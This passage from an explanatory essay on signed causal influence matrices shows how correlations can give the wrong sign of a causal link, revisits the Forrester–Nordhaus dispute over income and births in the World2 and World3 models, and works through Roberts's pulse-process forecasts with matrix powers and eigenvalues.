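Each unit of output directly raises population by 0.5 but also brings 0.8 units of pollution, which lower population by 0.8. A chart of population against output therefore has a slope of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, although the direct effect is positive.

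The slope of −0.3 is the correct total effect, so its sign would be right in a matrix that left out pollution. In a matrix that includes pollution, using −0.3 as the direct effect would count the damage from pollution twice, because the model would add a further −0.8 through pollution, for a total of −1.1.

If pollution is always exactly 0.8 times output, no regression can recover the direct effect. The equations y = 0.5x − 1.0z, y = 0.1x − 0.5z and y = −0.3x all fit the data equally well. The modeller needs years in which pollution was higher or lower than output alone would predict, as here:

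| Year | Output x | Pollution z | Population y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.4 | −1.4 |

A regression of population on output alone still gives −0.3. A regression on both output and pollution gives exactly 0.5 and −1.0.

This remedy depends on measuring pollution well. In the table, pollution differs from 0.8 times output by only 0.2 each year, and the regression relies entirely on those small differences. In a long record with the same pattern and random errors of about 0.2 in the pollution figures, the estimated effect of pollution shrinks by half, to −0.5. The rest of pollution's effect is attributed to output, whose estimated effect falls from 0.5 to 0.1. With errors of about 0.35 it falls to −0.1, so the sign is wrong even though the modeller included the right variables. Errors of that size would not look alarming,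 because pollution itself varies by about 0.9.

### Control

Some variables move together because someone, or some device, is trying to keep one of them steady. A thermostat turns up the heating when the weather gets colder. Suppose the heating makes up for 80 per cent of any change outside:

heating = −0.8 × outside temperature  
indoor temperature = outside temperature + heating = 0.2 × outside temperature

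Suppose a house's heating makes up for 80% of any drop in outdoor temperature. When it is 10 degrees colder outside than normal, the heating adds 8 degrees more than normal, and the room is 2 degrees colder than normal. When it is 5 degrees colder outside, the heating adds 4 degrees more, and the room is 1 degree colder. The correlation between heating and indoor temperature is −1, even though each extra degree of heating makes the room one degree warmer than it would otherwise be.

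A better thermostat makes the correlation between heating and room temperature disappear. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller that keeps adjusting its output until the controlled quantity reaches its target. Variables with direct links appeared unrelated. For example, the correlation between the output and the quantity it controlled was 0.002. The strongest correlation, −0.999, was between the output and the outside disturbance, which affected the output only indirectly. Adding a time delay to the simulation or comparing values from different times made little difference, so looking for a later effect does not solve the problem.

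Governments often respond to a problem by doing more to reduce it as it gets worse, which can give a correlation the wrong sign. In Maruyama's diagram of a city, sanitation reduces bacteria, so that link has a minus. But if the city spends most on sanitation during outbreaks, spending and bacteria will rise and fall together, and a modeller who trusts the correlation will give the link a plus. The loop from population through modernisation, sanitation and disease then has one minus sign instead of two, so the diagram shows a balancing loop instead of a reinforcing one.

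Including the outside temperature in the regression would help only if the heating sometimes changed for another reason. In his second simulation, Kennaway let the target vary independently of the disturbance, as if people in the house kept changing the thermostat setting. The correlation between the controller's output and the controlled quantity rose to +0.72, which has the correct sign. For a city, the equivalent would be a change in sanitation spending unrelated to disease, such as a grant that arrived on a fixed date.

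### Accumulation

A falling inflow can accompany a rising stock, as with births and population. In this example, the outflow is always 5 and the stock starts at 100:

| Year | Inflow | Outflow | Stock at end of year | Change in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 105 | +5 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 109 | +4 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 112 | +3 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 114 | +2 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 115 | +1 |

The correlation between inflow and stock is −0.97, even though every unit of inflow adds a unit to the stock. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere behaves this way. If emissions fall but still exceed what oceans and plants absorb, the concentration keeps rising. Anyone who inferred the sign from the two curves would conclude that emissions reduce carbon dioxide.

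The remedy is to correlate the inflow with the change in the stock, which gives exactly +1 in the table. Differencing both series, as for unrelated trends, would not work because the inflow changes by −1 every year, so its changes have no variation to correlate with anything. More generally, differencing both series compares a flow with its own rate of change, and Kennaway proves that a smooth variable that stays within bounds has a long-run correlation of zero with its own rate of change. A modeller therefore has to know which variables are stocks before choosing how to treat the data.

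If the outflow also varies, the modeller has to include it. A country's population can shrink in a year of many births if even more people emigrate. The interval between observations also matters. In Kennaway's example, the current through a capacitor always equals a constant times the rate of change of its voltage. If the voltage varies at random and someone measures both too rarely, the readings look like unrelated noise, and no statistical measure can recover the connection.

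### Common causes

A common cause can also reverse a sign. Suppose food aid raises a country's food supply, drought lowers it, and donors send more aid in worse droughts. The equations for output and pollution can describe this case too, with x as aid, z as drought and y as the food supply. In the data, food supply again falls by 0.3 for each extra unit of aid, although each unit of aid raises it by 0.5.

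The same numbers mean different things in the two examples. Output caused the pollution, so −0.3 was output's total effect. Aid doesn't cause drought, so its direct and total effects are both +0.5, and −0.3 is wrong for both. The modeller can't tell from the data which case applies, and has to know whether x causes z or z causes x. The disagreement over whether income raises or lowers births in Forrester's World2 involves a similar problem, since income rises along with schooling and other things that affect family size.

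Adding variables to a regression can also produce the wrong sign. If x and y both affect z, holding z fixed creates a relation between x and y that does not otherwise exist. For example, in a closed economy with no government, output is consumption plus investment, so in years with the same output, higher consumption means lower investment. A regression of investment on consumption and output will therefore give consumption a minus sign, even if consumer spending encourages firms to invest.

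### Reversed causation and feedback

When two variables affect each other within the same period, one slope has to represent both effects. Suppose that

inflation = −0.3 × interest rate + other shocks to inflation  
interest rate = 0.5 × inflation + other shocks to the interest rate

If the shocks to inflation and to the interest rate are equally large and uncorrelated, a regression of inflation on the interest rate gives a slope of (−0.3 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5²) = +0.16. The sign is wrong because the central bank's reaction to inflation (0.5) is stronger than inflation's reaction to the interest rate (−0.3). If the shocks to inflation are half as large, the slope is −0.16 and the sign is right. The sign of the slope therefore depends on the relative size of the shocks during the period, as well as on the causal effects.

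More data of the same kind would not reveal the true sign, because two variables provide only three numbers (the variance of each and the correlation between them), but the two equations have four unknowns (the two effects and the sizes of the two shocks). An effect of +0.16 with no reaction from the central bank would fit the data as well as an effect of −0.3 with a reaction of 0.5.

Beaver (1974), in *The Effects of Causal Feedback On Ordinary Least-Squares Estimators*, finds that the bias tends to be small when the feedback is indirect or includes a weak link. In the example, if the central bank's reaction is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the slope is −0.20, which has the right sign and two-thirds of the right size. World models have some links of this kind, because population takes decades to respond to many influences. But yearly data on prices, output and investment contain many quick reactions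 in both directions.

### The wrong lag

When an effect is delayed, the correlation between cause and effect in the same year can have the wrong sign. Suppose the price of grain alternates yearly between high and low, and farmers plant more after a high-price year. Harvests are then large in low-price years and small in high-price years. The correlation between price and the same year's harvest is −1, but between price and the next year's harvest it is +1.

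Testing several lags can uncover a delayed effect, but it also makes a false finding more likely. If a modeller tests ten lags between two unrelated variables at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false finding is about 40 per cent if the tests are independent. In series that move in cycles, some lag will give a strong positive correlation and another a strong negative one. The modeller therefore needs a reason for the delay, such as the time between planting and harvest, before looking at the results.

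### Mirage correlations

In the 1990s, studies using measurements from a pier in southern California found that warmer water was good for sardines. By 2010, new studies had concluded that this correlation was misleading. The ecologist George Sugihara calls such associations mirages because they appear, disappear or change sign even when no one has changed the system.

A mirage does not require a link that changes sign. Suppose rabbits feed foxes, so more rabbits make the number of foxes grow faster, and foxes eat rabbits, so more foxes make the number of rabbits grow more slowly. The signs of both links are constant, but the two populations go through four phases:

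| Phase | Rabbits | Foxes | Correlation within the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falling | Rising | Negative |
| 2 | Falling | Falling | Positive |
| 3 | Rising | Falling | Negative |
| 4 | Rising | Rising | Positive |

Yule worked out the correlation between two smooth waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Over a whole cycle it is zero, but in a record that covers only a tenth of the cycle, it is nearly always close to +1 or −1. If a world model contains a cycle of several centuries, the fifty or a hundred years of available data may cover only one phase.

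Averaging over a long record does not stop correlation from giving the wrong causal sign. *Identifying Keystone Species in the Human Gut Microbiome from Metagenomic Timeseries* (2014) reports simulations of bacterial communities in which species helped or harmed one another according to known rules. The correlations between species had no obvious relationship to these interactions.

Sometimes the sign of the link itself changes, as in Roberts's example of population growth that promotes modernisation only while a city is small. *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (2020) presents an algorithm for such cases, which divides the record into periods and estimates the links separately for each. In simulations where a link was positive in some periods and negative in others, the algorithm recovered both signs and most of the boundaries between the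 periods. Each state of the system must occur often enough in the record to estimate its links.

### Senge's experiments

Counting how often a method gets signs right requires data whose true structure is known. The MIT experiments by Senge, Mass and Morecroft allow such a count because Sommer printed their estimates beside the true coefficients of the model that produced the data. The estimates come from four of the equations for the growing firm, which cover order backlog, production capacity, the hiring of salesmen and average deliveries.

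| Estimates | Method | Signs right |
|---|---|---|
| Senge, 1974 | Generalised least squares | 15 of 17 |
| Senge, 1977 | Generalised least squares | 15 of 15 |
| Mass and Senge, 1978 | Ordinary least squares | 5 of 5 |
| Morecroft, 1977 | Ordinary least squares | 4 of 7 |
| Morecroft, 1977 | Instrumental variables | 7 of 7 |

Senge's 1977 experiment, which the MIT group used as evidence against regression, therefore got every sign right. The sizes were much worse. In the backlog equation, the estimates were between 48 and 60 per cent of the true values. In the equation for average deliveries, one coefficient was only a tenth of its true value, which implied that the firm averaged its deliveries over about ten months instead of one. Morecroft's instrumental-variable estimates had the right signs too, but one of them was 23 times too large. (An instrumental variable affects the cause but has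 no other route to the effect, so it gives the modeller variation in the cause that the effect did not produce.)

Measurement error explains why the signs were often right when the sizes were wrong. With a single cause, random errors in measuring it divide the estimated coefficient by

1 + (variance of the errors / variance of the true cause)

For the delay that came out as 9.3 months instead of 4, Sommer estimated the two variances at 0.475 and 0.351. The divisor is then 1 + 0.475 / 0.351 = 2.35, which reduces the true coefficient of 0.25 to 0.106, close to the 0.107 from his regression. With a single cause, the divisor is never less than 1, so this kind of error can shrink a coefficient but not reverse its sign. With several correlated causes, it can reverse the sign, as in the example of output and pollution. Morecroft's three wrong signs were in the backlog equation, whose terms included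 the backlog, its square and its cube, with the last two scaled by production capacity.

When an equation contains a variable, its square and its cube, the sign of the link depends on all three coefficients together, so a single coefficient can have the opposite sign from the link. One of Sommer's own regressions, for orders of new production capacity, had all four signs wrong, yet when his index of late deliveries is 1, the fitted curve has a slope of 0.037, close to the true slope of 0.043. Morecroft's mistake was more serious. With his three wrong coefficients, a larger backlog makes the backlog grow further, whatever its level, which turns the firm's balancing loop into a reinforcing one.

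Peterson's *Statistical Tools for System Dynamics* (1976) responded to Senge's results with tools for estimating models from noisy and incomplete data, even when most variables are unmeasured. Sommer accepted that a sophisticated method of this kind could avoid the problems in Senge's experiments, but thought careful ordinary regression did nearly as well.

### Benchmarks of causal discovery

In more recent tests, algorithms have to find the links as well as estimate them. Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, generated artificial series from nine networks of four, six or eight variables and ran eight methods on 1,000 observations from each network. Every link had a strength between 0.3 and 0.8 and a random sign.

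The Granger test found 65 per cent of the true links, but 67 per cent of the links it reported were false, so a modeller who drew every significant link would have to give signs to about two false links for each true one. Ferdous and Gani attribute the false links to the test's inability to distinguish direct effects from effects that pass through another variable. A partial-correlation version of PCMCI, which holds other past values fixed, also found 65 per cent of the true links, but only 12 per cent of the links it reported were false.

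The best method, DYNOTEARS, searches for a small set of weights that predicts all the series at once. It scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of true links found and the share of reported links that are true. But Ferdous and Gani noticed that variables further down a causal chain tended to vary more in their artificial data. A crude method that sorted the variables by how much they varied scored 0.93. When they standardised the series, which removed this clue, DYNOTEARS's score fell to 0.82.

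The lower score, 0.82, is the better guide for world models, because how much an indicator varies depends on its units. Population figures vary a thousand times as much in millions as in billions. Even 0.82 is probably optimistic, because Ferdous and Gani used the true network to choose each method's settings, which nobody can do with real data, and none of the nine networks contains a feedback loop. Missing values lowered the scores further. Six of the eight methods could not run with them, and the better of the other two scored 0.75 when a fifth of the values were missing at random and 0.62 when the highest values of each variable were missing.

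The benchmark's links had random signs, but it scores only whether a method found each link and its direction, so a method could get every sign wrong and still get a perfect score.

*Inferring correlations associated to causal interactions in brain signals using autoregressive models* (2018) used the coefficients on past values, instead of the plain correlation, to decide whether one group of simulated neurons excited or inhibited another. In 30 circuits of three groups each, this method gave the correct sign for all 88 links, 48 excitatory and 40 inhibitory. Schoenberg also recovered every sign in his noise-free simulation of three stocks.

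These results show that data can reveal signs when the system is small and the modeller can observe all of it. World data, by contrast, has short records, variables that trend together and many unmeasured causes. Nobody has yet reported how many signs were correct on a benchmark that combines these three features with feedback loops.

### What data can establish

The most convincing evidence for a causal sign comes from cases where something otherwise unrelated to the effect changes the cause. This can be a researcher in an experiment, or a law, an accident or the weather in a natural experiment.

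Suppose two similar towns each have 10.0 deaths per thousand people a year. A coal power station opens in one of them, and medicine improves in both over the next ten years. The death rate falls to 9.0 in the town without the station and to 9.6 in the town with it. In the polluted town, pollution rose while deaths fell, so the correlation is negative, as if pollution prevented deaths. But compared with the other town, deaths are 0.6 per thousand higher than they would otherwise have been. A link's sign is defined by this comparison, so the link from pollution to deaths is positive.

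The comparison works only if the two towns' death rates would have changed in the same way without the power station. If planners had put it in the poorer town, where hospitals were improving more slowly, some of the difference would be due to the hospitals. The modeller can check this by comparing how the two towns' death rates changed in the decade before the station opened.

Even a sound experiment in one part of the world can mislead about the size of a global effect, and sometimes about its sign. A country can raise its output by exporting more than it imports, but all countries together cannot. A region whose harvest fails can buy food elsewhere, so a local crop failure may have much less effect on deaths than a global one would.

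Experiments on controlled systems need to be interpreted differently. If a researcher raises the heating by hand and the indoor temperature doesn't change, another heater may have reduced its output. Kennaway points out that in some systems the lack of response to a deliberate change is evidence of a causal connection.

Without a suitable experiment, the modeller can adjust for other causes and then work out how large an error would reverse the result. In the example of output and pollution, output's effect stays positive as long as the random errors in the pollution figures are below about 0.26. The positive sign is fairly safe if the statistical office reports errors of around 0.1, but not if nobody knows how large the errors are.

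*Sign Identifiability of Causal Effects in Stationary Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies when data can determine the sign of a link in a system with feedback, even if they cannot determine its size. It assumes that the modeller already knows which links exist. Some signs remain undetermined even with that knowledge. In the example of inflation and interest rates, a plus and a minus fit the data equally well.

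A cell whose sign the evidence cannot settle is best marked with a question mark. A zero would mean that there is no effect, and later users could not tell a guess from a well-supported sign. A computer cannot multiply a question mark, but it can run the model with each combination of possible signs. Five unknown signs give 32 versions of the matrix and ten give 1,024, which is still a small number for a computer. Any loop that includes an unknown link could be reinforcing or balancing, so the modeller can also see which loops depend on the missing evidence.

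## The dispute over income and births in Forrester's world model

William Nordhaus's 1973 attack on *World Dynamics* depended largely on his objection to one link in World2, from material standard of living to population growth. Forrester had made the link positive, but Nordhaus thought it should be negative, and both claimed that the same data supported them.

### The multipliers

World2 calculates births and deaths separately. Births in a year equal the population times a normal birth rate times four multipliers, one each for food, living standard, crowding and pollution. Deaths work the same way. The material standard of living is the capital per person outside farming, reduced as natural resources become harder to extract, and a value of 1 stands for the world average in 1970. WorldDynamics, a software version of the world models, lists the tables that Forrester printed in his book. With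 his normal rates of 40 births and 28 deaths per thousand people, and the other multipliers held at 1, they give:

| Living standard | Birth multiplier | Death multiplier | Births per 1,000 | Deaths per 1,000 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 48 | 84 | −3.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 44 | 50 | −0.6% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40 | 28 | +1.2% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 34 | 20 | +1.4% |
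| 3 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 30 | 15 | +1.5% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 28 | 14 | +1.4% |

In World2, the link from living standard to births is negative, as Nordhaus would have wanted, and so is the link to deaths. Population growth rises with living standard only because deaths fall faster than births. Nearly all of that rise comes below the 1970 living standard, and the growth rate barely changes between that level and five times that level. The positive link that Nordhaus and Forrester argued about is therefore the net effect of two negative links, and it is strong only for poor populations.

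Forrester's reasoning was mostly about survival. In *Churches at the Transition Between Growth and World Equilibrium*, a 1971 talk to mission officials of the National Council of Churches, he said that more food, better sanitation, technology and public health allow population to rise. He blamed the world's population growth on "people increasing production and production increasing population".

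The link from living standard to population growth is part of two important loops. In one, more people build more capital, which raises the living standard. With Forrester's plus sign on the link, the higher living standard speeds up population growth, so the loop is reinforcing. In the other, more people share the same capital, so the living standard falls and growth slows, which makes the loop balancing. Changing the plus to a minus makes the first loop balancing and the second reinforcing. Population growth that makes people richer then eventually stops, while growth that makes them poorer speeds up. A country could settle into a rich and stable population or get stuck in a poor and growing one, depending on where it started.

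### Nordhaus's objection

In an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), Nordhaus says that both MIT books make population grow faster as income per head rises, and that this leads to an "iron law" known since Malthus: "The only long-run state is one with everybody on the borderline of starvation." Any gain in income produces more people, who use up the gain. But he says that "almost every empirical study that has ever been made found exactly the contrary". He argued that if affluence slows population growth, population will level off by itself, as it was already beginning to do in the United States, and most of the other problems in the model will ease.

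He backed this with a calculation in a simplified version of World2. When he replaced rapid population growth with zero growth or a slight decline, he found greater affluence than the world had ever seen. Forrester's defenders had asked for this kind of test. In April 1972 the physicist Dennis Gabor wrote in a letter to *Science* that the rational way to reject the model was to show that its results depended critically on its assumptions. Martin Shubik, the reviewer whom Gabor was answering, replied that Forrester's books contained no evidence against such dependence.

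Nordhaus's calculation shows that the forecast depends heavily on population growth. It is weaker evidence about the disputed link between income and births, because he held population constant regardless of income. He relied on the empirical studies for the claim that affluence would stop population growth.

The iron law is also too strong as a description of World2. Suppose that, compared with 1970, people live three times as well, the world is 2.35 times as crowded, and each person has 10 per cent less food, with resources and pollution unchanged. Forrester's tables then give about 22 births and 22 deaths per thousand, so population is steady and nobody is close to starving. In the full model, the pollution from so much industry would soon upset this balance. The tables support a weaker version of Nordhaus's complaint. Above about two-thirds of the 1970 living standard, population keeps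 growing however rich people become, until hunger, crowding or pollution stops it.

### The graph and the reply

Nordhaus's review plotted birth rates against gross national product for several countries, together with a curve labelled as Forrester's assumption. The curve sloped in the opposite direction to the data. In *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018), Ugo Bardi, a chemist at the University of Florence, objects that the curve is "not Forrester's assumption", because Nordhaus had taken one relationship out of the model and held everything else constant.

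Nordhaus himself, in a passage Bardi quotes, describes the curve as the response of population to rising non-food consumption with density, pollution and food held constant. The curve matches Forrester's tables, but Nordhaus was wrong to compare it with data in which nothing was held constant.

In their 1974 reply in *Policy Sciences*, Forrester, Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass pointed out that the data reflected the combined result of everything that changes as countries develop, while the curve showed a partial effect. They then ran the whole of World2 and plotted its birth rates against its income. The result sloped the same way as the real data, and they concluded that Nordhaus's figures supported the model. While the review was still circulating privately, Forrester had already complained to Oltmans that Nordhaus was comparing the data with "superficially similar but quite different concepts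 in the model".

It is easy to see from the tables how a positive partial effect can produce a falling line. Suppose that the living standard doubles from 1 to 2 while crowding also doubles, with food and pollution unchanged:

- at a living standard of 1 and crowding of 1, births are 40 and deaths 28 per thousand, so growth is 1.2 per cent;
- at a living standard of 2 and crowding of 2, births are 30.6 and deaths 23.5, so growth is 0.7 per cent.

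Crowding caused the slowdown in population growth, although a graph shows growth falling as people get richer. If crowding had stayed at 1, the same doubling of the living standard would have raised growth to 1.4 per cent.

The system dynamicist Magne Myrtveit re-examined the dispute thirty years later and, according to Bardi, reached the same conclusion as Forrester about the birth rates. In *The World Model Controversy* (2005), Myrtveit classes the wider debate as mixed, meaning that the two sides disagreed about facts, theories, principles and values.

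### What the pattern can and cannot settle

The reply is right that the falling line does not refute a positive partial effect. Its further claim that the data support World2 does not follow, because other models give the same line. Suppose crowding has no effect and each extra unit of living standard lowers growth by 0.5 points. This model also gives growth of 1.2 per cent at a living standard of 1 and 0.7 per cent at 2, and it has Nordhaus's negative sign.

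The usual check on World2 could not separate the two either, because living standards, crowding and pollution all rose together over the period it covered. Hecox (1976) writes in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that Forrester tested the model's relationships, especially the intuitive ones, by running it from 1900 to 1970 to see whether it followed the historical patterns.

The two models do disagree about people who are rich without being crowded. World2 has them growing at 1.4 per cent and the rival at 0.7. The United States in 1970 was such a place, with fewer people per square kilometre than the average for the world's land. Give it a living standard of 4, food 25 per cent better than the world average, and average crowding and pollution, all of which are rough but cautious figures. World2's tables then give:

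| | World2's tables | United States, 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Births per 1,000 | 32 | about 18 |
| Deaths per 1,000 | 10 | about 9.5 |
| Growth without migration | 2.2% | 0.9% |

If American pollution were seven times the world average, the model's growth rate would still be about 1.9 per cent. The model gets deaths almost exactly right, and the whole error is in births.

Forrester could fairly answer that he built World2 to describe the whole world, not one country. But the dispute is about a world as rich as the United States, which would presumably behave somewhat like that country. In the living-standard table, the birth multiplier stops falling at 0.7, which leaves 28 births per thousand against 14 deaths however rich people become. If it had kept falling to 0.35, births would have equalled deaths and affluence alone would have stopped population growth. So Nordhaus was wrong about what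 his graph proved but right that the birth assumption fails for rich populations. The model makes the negative effect of living standards on births too small, so the link from income to births is flat at high incomes, where it should turn negative.

To deal with such uncertain numbers, Nordhaus (1975) later proposed in *World Modelling from the Bottom Up* that modellers give each coefficient a range of probable values and work out the resulting range of forecasts. The last few entries in the birth table would have been good candidates for this, since hardly any population had yet lived at the levels they cover.

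### Evidence that isolates income

In 1974, neither side had evidence from cases where income changed while everything else stayed the same. Economists have since found such cases, mostly in rich countries.

Lotteries come closest to an experiment, because among people with the same number of tickets, luck decides who wins. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2023) followed Swedish lottery players in *Fortunate Families?*. Large wins led men to have more children but had no detectable effect on how many children women had.

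*Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility* (Kearney and Wilson, 2018) studies the American fracking boom, which raised the wages of men without a college education in places that happened to lie above shale. Each extra $1,000 of oil and gas production per resident was associated with about six more births per 1,000 young women, and births rose both inside and outside marriage. A boom also changes a town's rents, migration and mood, so the study doesn't completely isolate the effect of income, but it comes much closer than comparing countries such as Sweden and India.

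The evidence from job losses is less clear. Lindo (2010), in *Are Children Really Inferior Goods?*, found that American couples ended up with fewer children after the husband lost his job. Huttunen and Kellokumpu (2016), in *The Effect of Job Displacement on Couples' Fertility Decisions*, studied Finnish plant closures and found about three fewer children for every 100 women who lost their jobs. When men lost theirs, the family lost more income for longer, yet the number of children did not change. Lost income therefore apparently did not cause the decline among the Finnish women. A woman who has to start again in a new job may put off having a child for career reasons.

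Together, these studies suggest that money itself has a small positive effect on births. The raw comparison between countries suggests a negative sign, as in World2's birth table, where a higher living standard means fewer births.

The apparent contradiction arises because World2's living standard includes far more than income. Someone who wins a lottery has more money but the same schooling, contraceptives and chance that a child will survive. Forrester told Oltmans that capital in the model includes education and the results of scientific research, because nothing else in the model represents them. A country whose living standard rises from 1 to 4 in the model has also built schools and trained doctors.

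This weakens the 1974 reply, which argued that other causes, represented separately in the model, explain why the populations of richer countries grow more slowly. If schooling is part of the living standard, its effect on births belongs inside the disputed link and moves the sign towards Nordhaus's minus. The lottery results are not enough to support Forrester's plus either, because they concern a narrower quantity and do not cover deaths, which account for all of the rise in growth in his table. His plus is plausible for very poor populations, because better food, water and medicine keep people alive before they change how many children parents want. For rich populations, the combined effect is probably negative.

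### How World3 modelled family size

Nordhaus told Oltmans that both MIT books made the same assumption, though he was less sure about the second. But World3 treats births quite differently. Science for the People's *The Limits to Capitalist Growth*, a critical review from the left, reports that the team related national income per head to birth and death rates in different countries to calculate how much economic growth slows population growth.

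World3 divides the population into four age groups, as the equations listed by WorldDynamics show, and births enter the youngest. Births depend on how many women are of childbearing age, how many children couples want and how well they can control their fertility. Couples also want extra births to make up for children they expect to lose, so better health lowers births after a lag in which parents come to trust it.

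Income affects the desired number of children in two ways, with opposite signs. The slower effect is negative, because the social norm for family size falls by 40 per cent as industrial output per person rises from zero to $800 a year, in 1968 dollars, with a delay of about twenty years. There is also a quick positive effect, in which families want more children when their income is above what they have recently become used to, and fewer when it is below.

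With a base of four children, the tables give the following desired family sizes:

| Industrial output per person | Income 20% below expectation | Income as expected | Income 20% above expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| $800 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

Reading down a column gives Nordhaus's negative sign, and reading along a row gives a positive one, like that in the fracking towns. A modeller using a single sign for the effect of income would leave out one of these. The numbers are rough judgements, and the sudden-income effect looks large compared with modern evidence, but the structure allows for both findings.

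World3's standard run still ends in collapse, mainly because resources become too costly to extract. A world model can therefore overshoot and collapse even when rising income brings smaller families, so correcting the births in World2 might not have prevented its collapse. Nordhaus raised other objections that could have mattered more, including World2's lack of technical progress and of prices that rise as a resource runs short.

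## Computing a forecast from the matrix, and the effect of one wrong sign

Once every cell of a signed influence matrix has a value, a computer can trace what follows from a change in any variable. Roberts did this with a rule he called a pulse process. Someone changes one variable once, and in each later period every variable that has just changed passes its change along its outgoing links. A plus link passes on the same change and a minus link passes on the opposite:

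next value of X = present value of X + any outside change to X + the sum, over all causes Y, of (sign of Y→X) × (latest change in Y)

The rule works on changes, whereas the matrix F in Pasdirtz's component models multiplies levels. Under the rule, if output rises by 1 and stays there, it affects population only once, a period later. A variable also doesn't return to normal on its own, so it keeps its new value until another change reaches it.

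Roberts and Brown (1975), in *Signed Digraphs and the Energy Crisis*, put the rule in matrix form. If the row p[t] lists the changes in all the variables in period t, and A is the matrix with causes in its rows, then p[t+1] = p[t] A. After t periods the changes are p[0] Aᵗ, where Aᵗ is the product of t copies of A. Adding up the periods gives a theorem from Roberts's original paper. After a one-unit rise in X, the total change that reaches Y within n periods is the entry in row X and column Y of

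A + A² + … + Aⁿ

If Y is X itself, the original unit comes on top.

### Five periods with one sign changed

In the three-variable example, population N raises output Q, output raises both population and pollution P, and pollution lowers population. If population rises by 1, the extra people raise output by 1 in period 1. In period 2, the extra output raises population and pollution by 1 each. In period 3, the people added in period 2 raise output by 1 again, while the added pollution lowers population by 1.

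The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation with a minus sign on Q→N, as if the lower birth rates of richer societies outweighed their better food and medicine.

| Period | Changes in (N, Q, P) as drawn | Changes with Q→N negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) |
| 4 | (1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, −1) |
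| 5 | (−2, 1, −1) | (2, 1, −1) |
| **Total** | **(0, 2, 1)** | **(2, 0, −1)** |

After five periods with the original signs, population is back where it started, output is up by 2 and pollution is up by 1. With one sign reversed, population is up by 2, output is back where it started and pollution is down by 1.

The wrong sign also shifts population in an unexpected direction, since making output harmful to people leaves more people alive in period 5. It changes the timing of the swings as well as their direction, so period 5 falls at a different point in each version's swings. One period later, population is up by 2 in both versions. A single date is therefore a poor basis for comparing two versions of a matrix.

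### Why powers of the matrix count routes

The entry of A² in row X and column Y is the sum, over every variable K, of (sign of X→K) × (sign of K→Y). Each product is 0 if either link is missing, +1 if the two signs match and −1 if they differ. The entry therefore equals the number of two-link routes from X to Y with an even number of minus signs, minus the number of routes with an odd number. Each further multiplication by A extends the routes by one link, so Aᵗ gives the same difference for routes of t links. A route may pass through a variable more than once.

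This explains the −2 for population in period 5. A five-link route from N back to N must take the two-link loop N→Q→N once and the three-link loop N→Q→P→N once. The loops can come in either order, so there are two routes, and each contains the one negative link, P→N.

### Growth, swings and decay

The same counting shows what happens in the long run. Let r[t] be the signed count of t-link routes from N back to N, and let s₂ and s₃ be the signs of the two-link and three-link loops. Every such route ends with one loop or the other, so

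r[t] = s₂ × r[t−2] + s₃ × r[t−3]

If r is multiplied by the same number λ every period, this becomes λ³ = s₂ λ + s₃. The three solutions are the eigenvalues of A. The dominant eigenvalue, the one with the largest absolute value, determines how a disturbance eventually develops in all three variables.

| Version | s₂ | s₃ | Dominant eigenvalue | What a disturbance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | + | − | −1.32 | Reverses direction every period and grows by 32 per cent |
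| Q→N negative | − | − | A complex pair of size 1.21 | Swings in waves of about five periods that grow by 21 per cent a period |
| P→N positive | + | + | +1.32 | Grows steadily by 32 per cent a period |

The equation contains only the signs of the loops. Reversing Q→P would therefore give the same eigenvalues as reversing P→N, because both links lie only on the three-link loop.

Roberts and Brown did the same calculation for Roberts's diagram of energy demand, deliberately reversing signs because a reversed sign can represent a policy. Under the electricity tariffs of the time, heavy users paid less per kilowatt-hour, so the arrow from energy use to price had a minus. The dominant eigenvalue of that diagram is about 1.43, so changes grow by about 43 per cent a period. If heavy users paid more instead, the arrow would have a plus, and every nonzero eigenvalue would have a size of exactly 1.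 Changes would then stop growing, although their sum could still rise without limit.

The arithmetic is the same whether the government changes the tariff or the modeller misreads it. An error on that one arrow would replace exponential growth with steady growth at most.

### What the signs leave out

Halving every weight in the example, so that each link is +0.5 or −0.5, halves every eigenvalue. The dominant eigenvalue falls in magnitude from 1.32 to 0.66, so disturbances now shrink by about a third each period. No sign has changed, so the signs alone do not determine whether this system is stable.

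A matrix of plain signs cannot represent a disturbance that fades gradually. The disturbance either vanishes completely within a few periods, persists, or grows. Roberts and Brown's proof relies on the fact that the nonzero eigenvalues of a whole-number matrix multiply to a nonzero whole number, so they cannot all be smaller than 1 in magnitude. A forecast of endless swings may therefore reflect only the decision to give every link a strength of 1.

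Roberts and Brown's second example shows how much the weights matter. A panel of experts drew a diagram of transport in San Diego and gave each link a weight. For instance, a 10 per cent rise in the price of a trip reduces the number of trips by 4.5 per cent. In the diagram's one loop, more trips mean more miles driven, more accidents, longer delays and so fewer trips. The product of the weights around the loop is −0.19, which gives eigenvalues of size 0.66, so the swings die out. If each weight were just +1 or −1, the eigenvalues would have size 1 and the swings would never end.

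San Diego's fuel use was rising steadily at the time. Roberts and Brown inferred that outside pressures were causing the rise, because the loop could not sustain it. Their inference depends on the experts' weights and assumes that the experts, who included only short-term effects, left out no reinforcing loop.

### Routes that disagree

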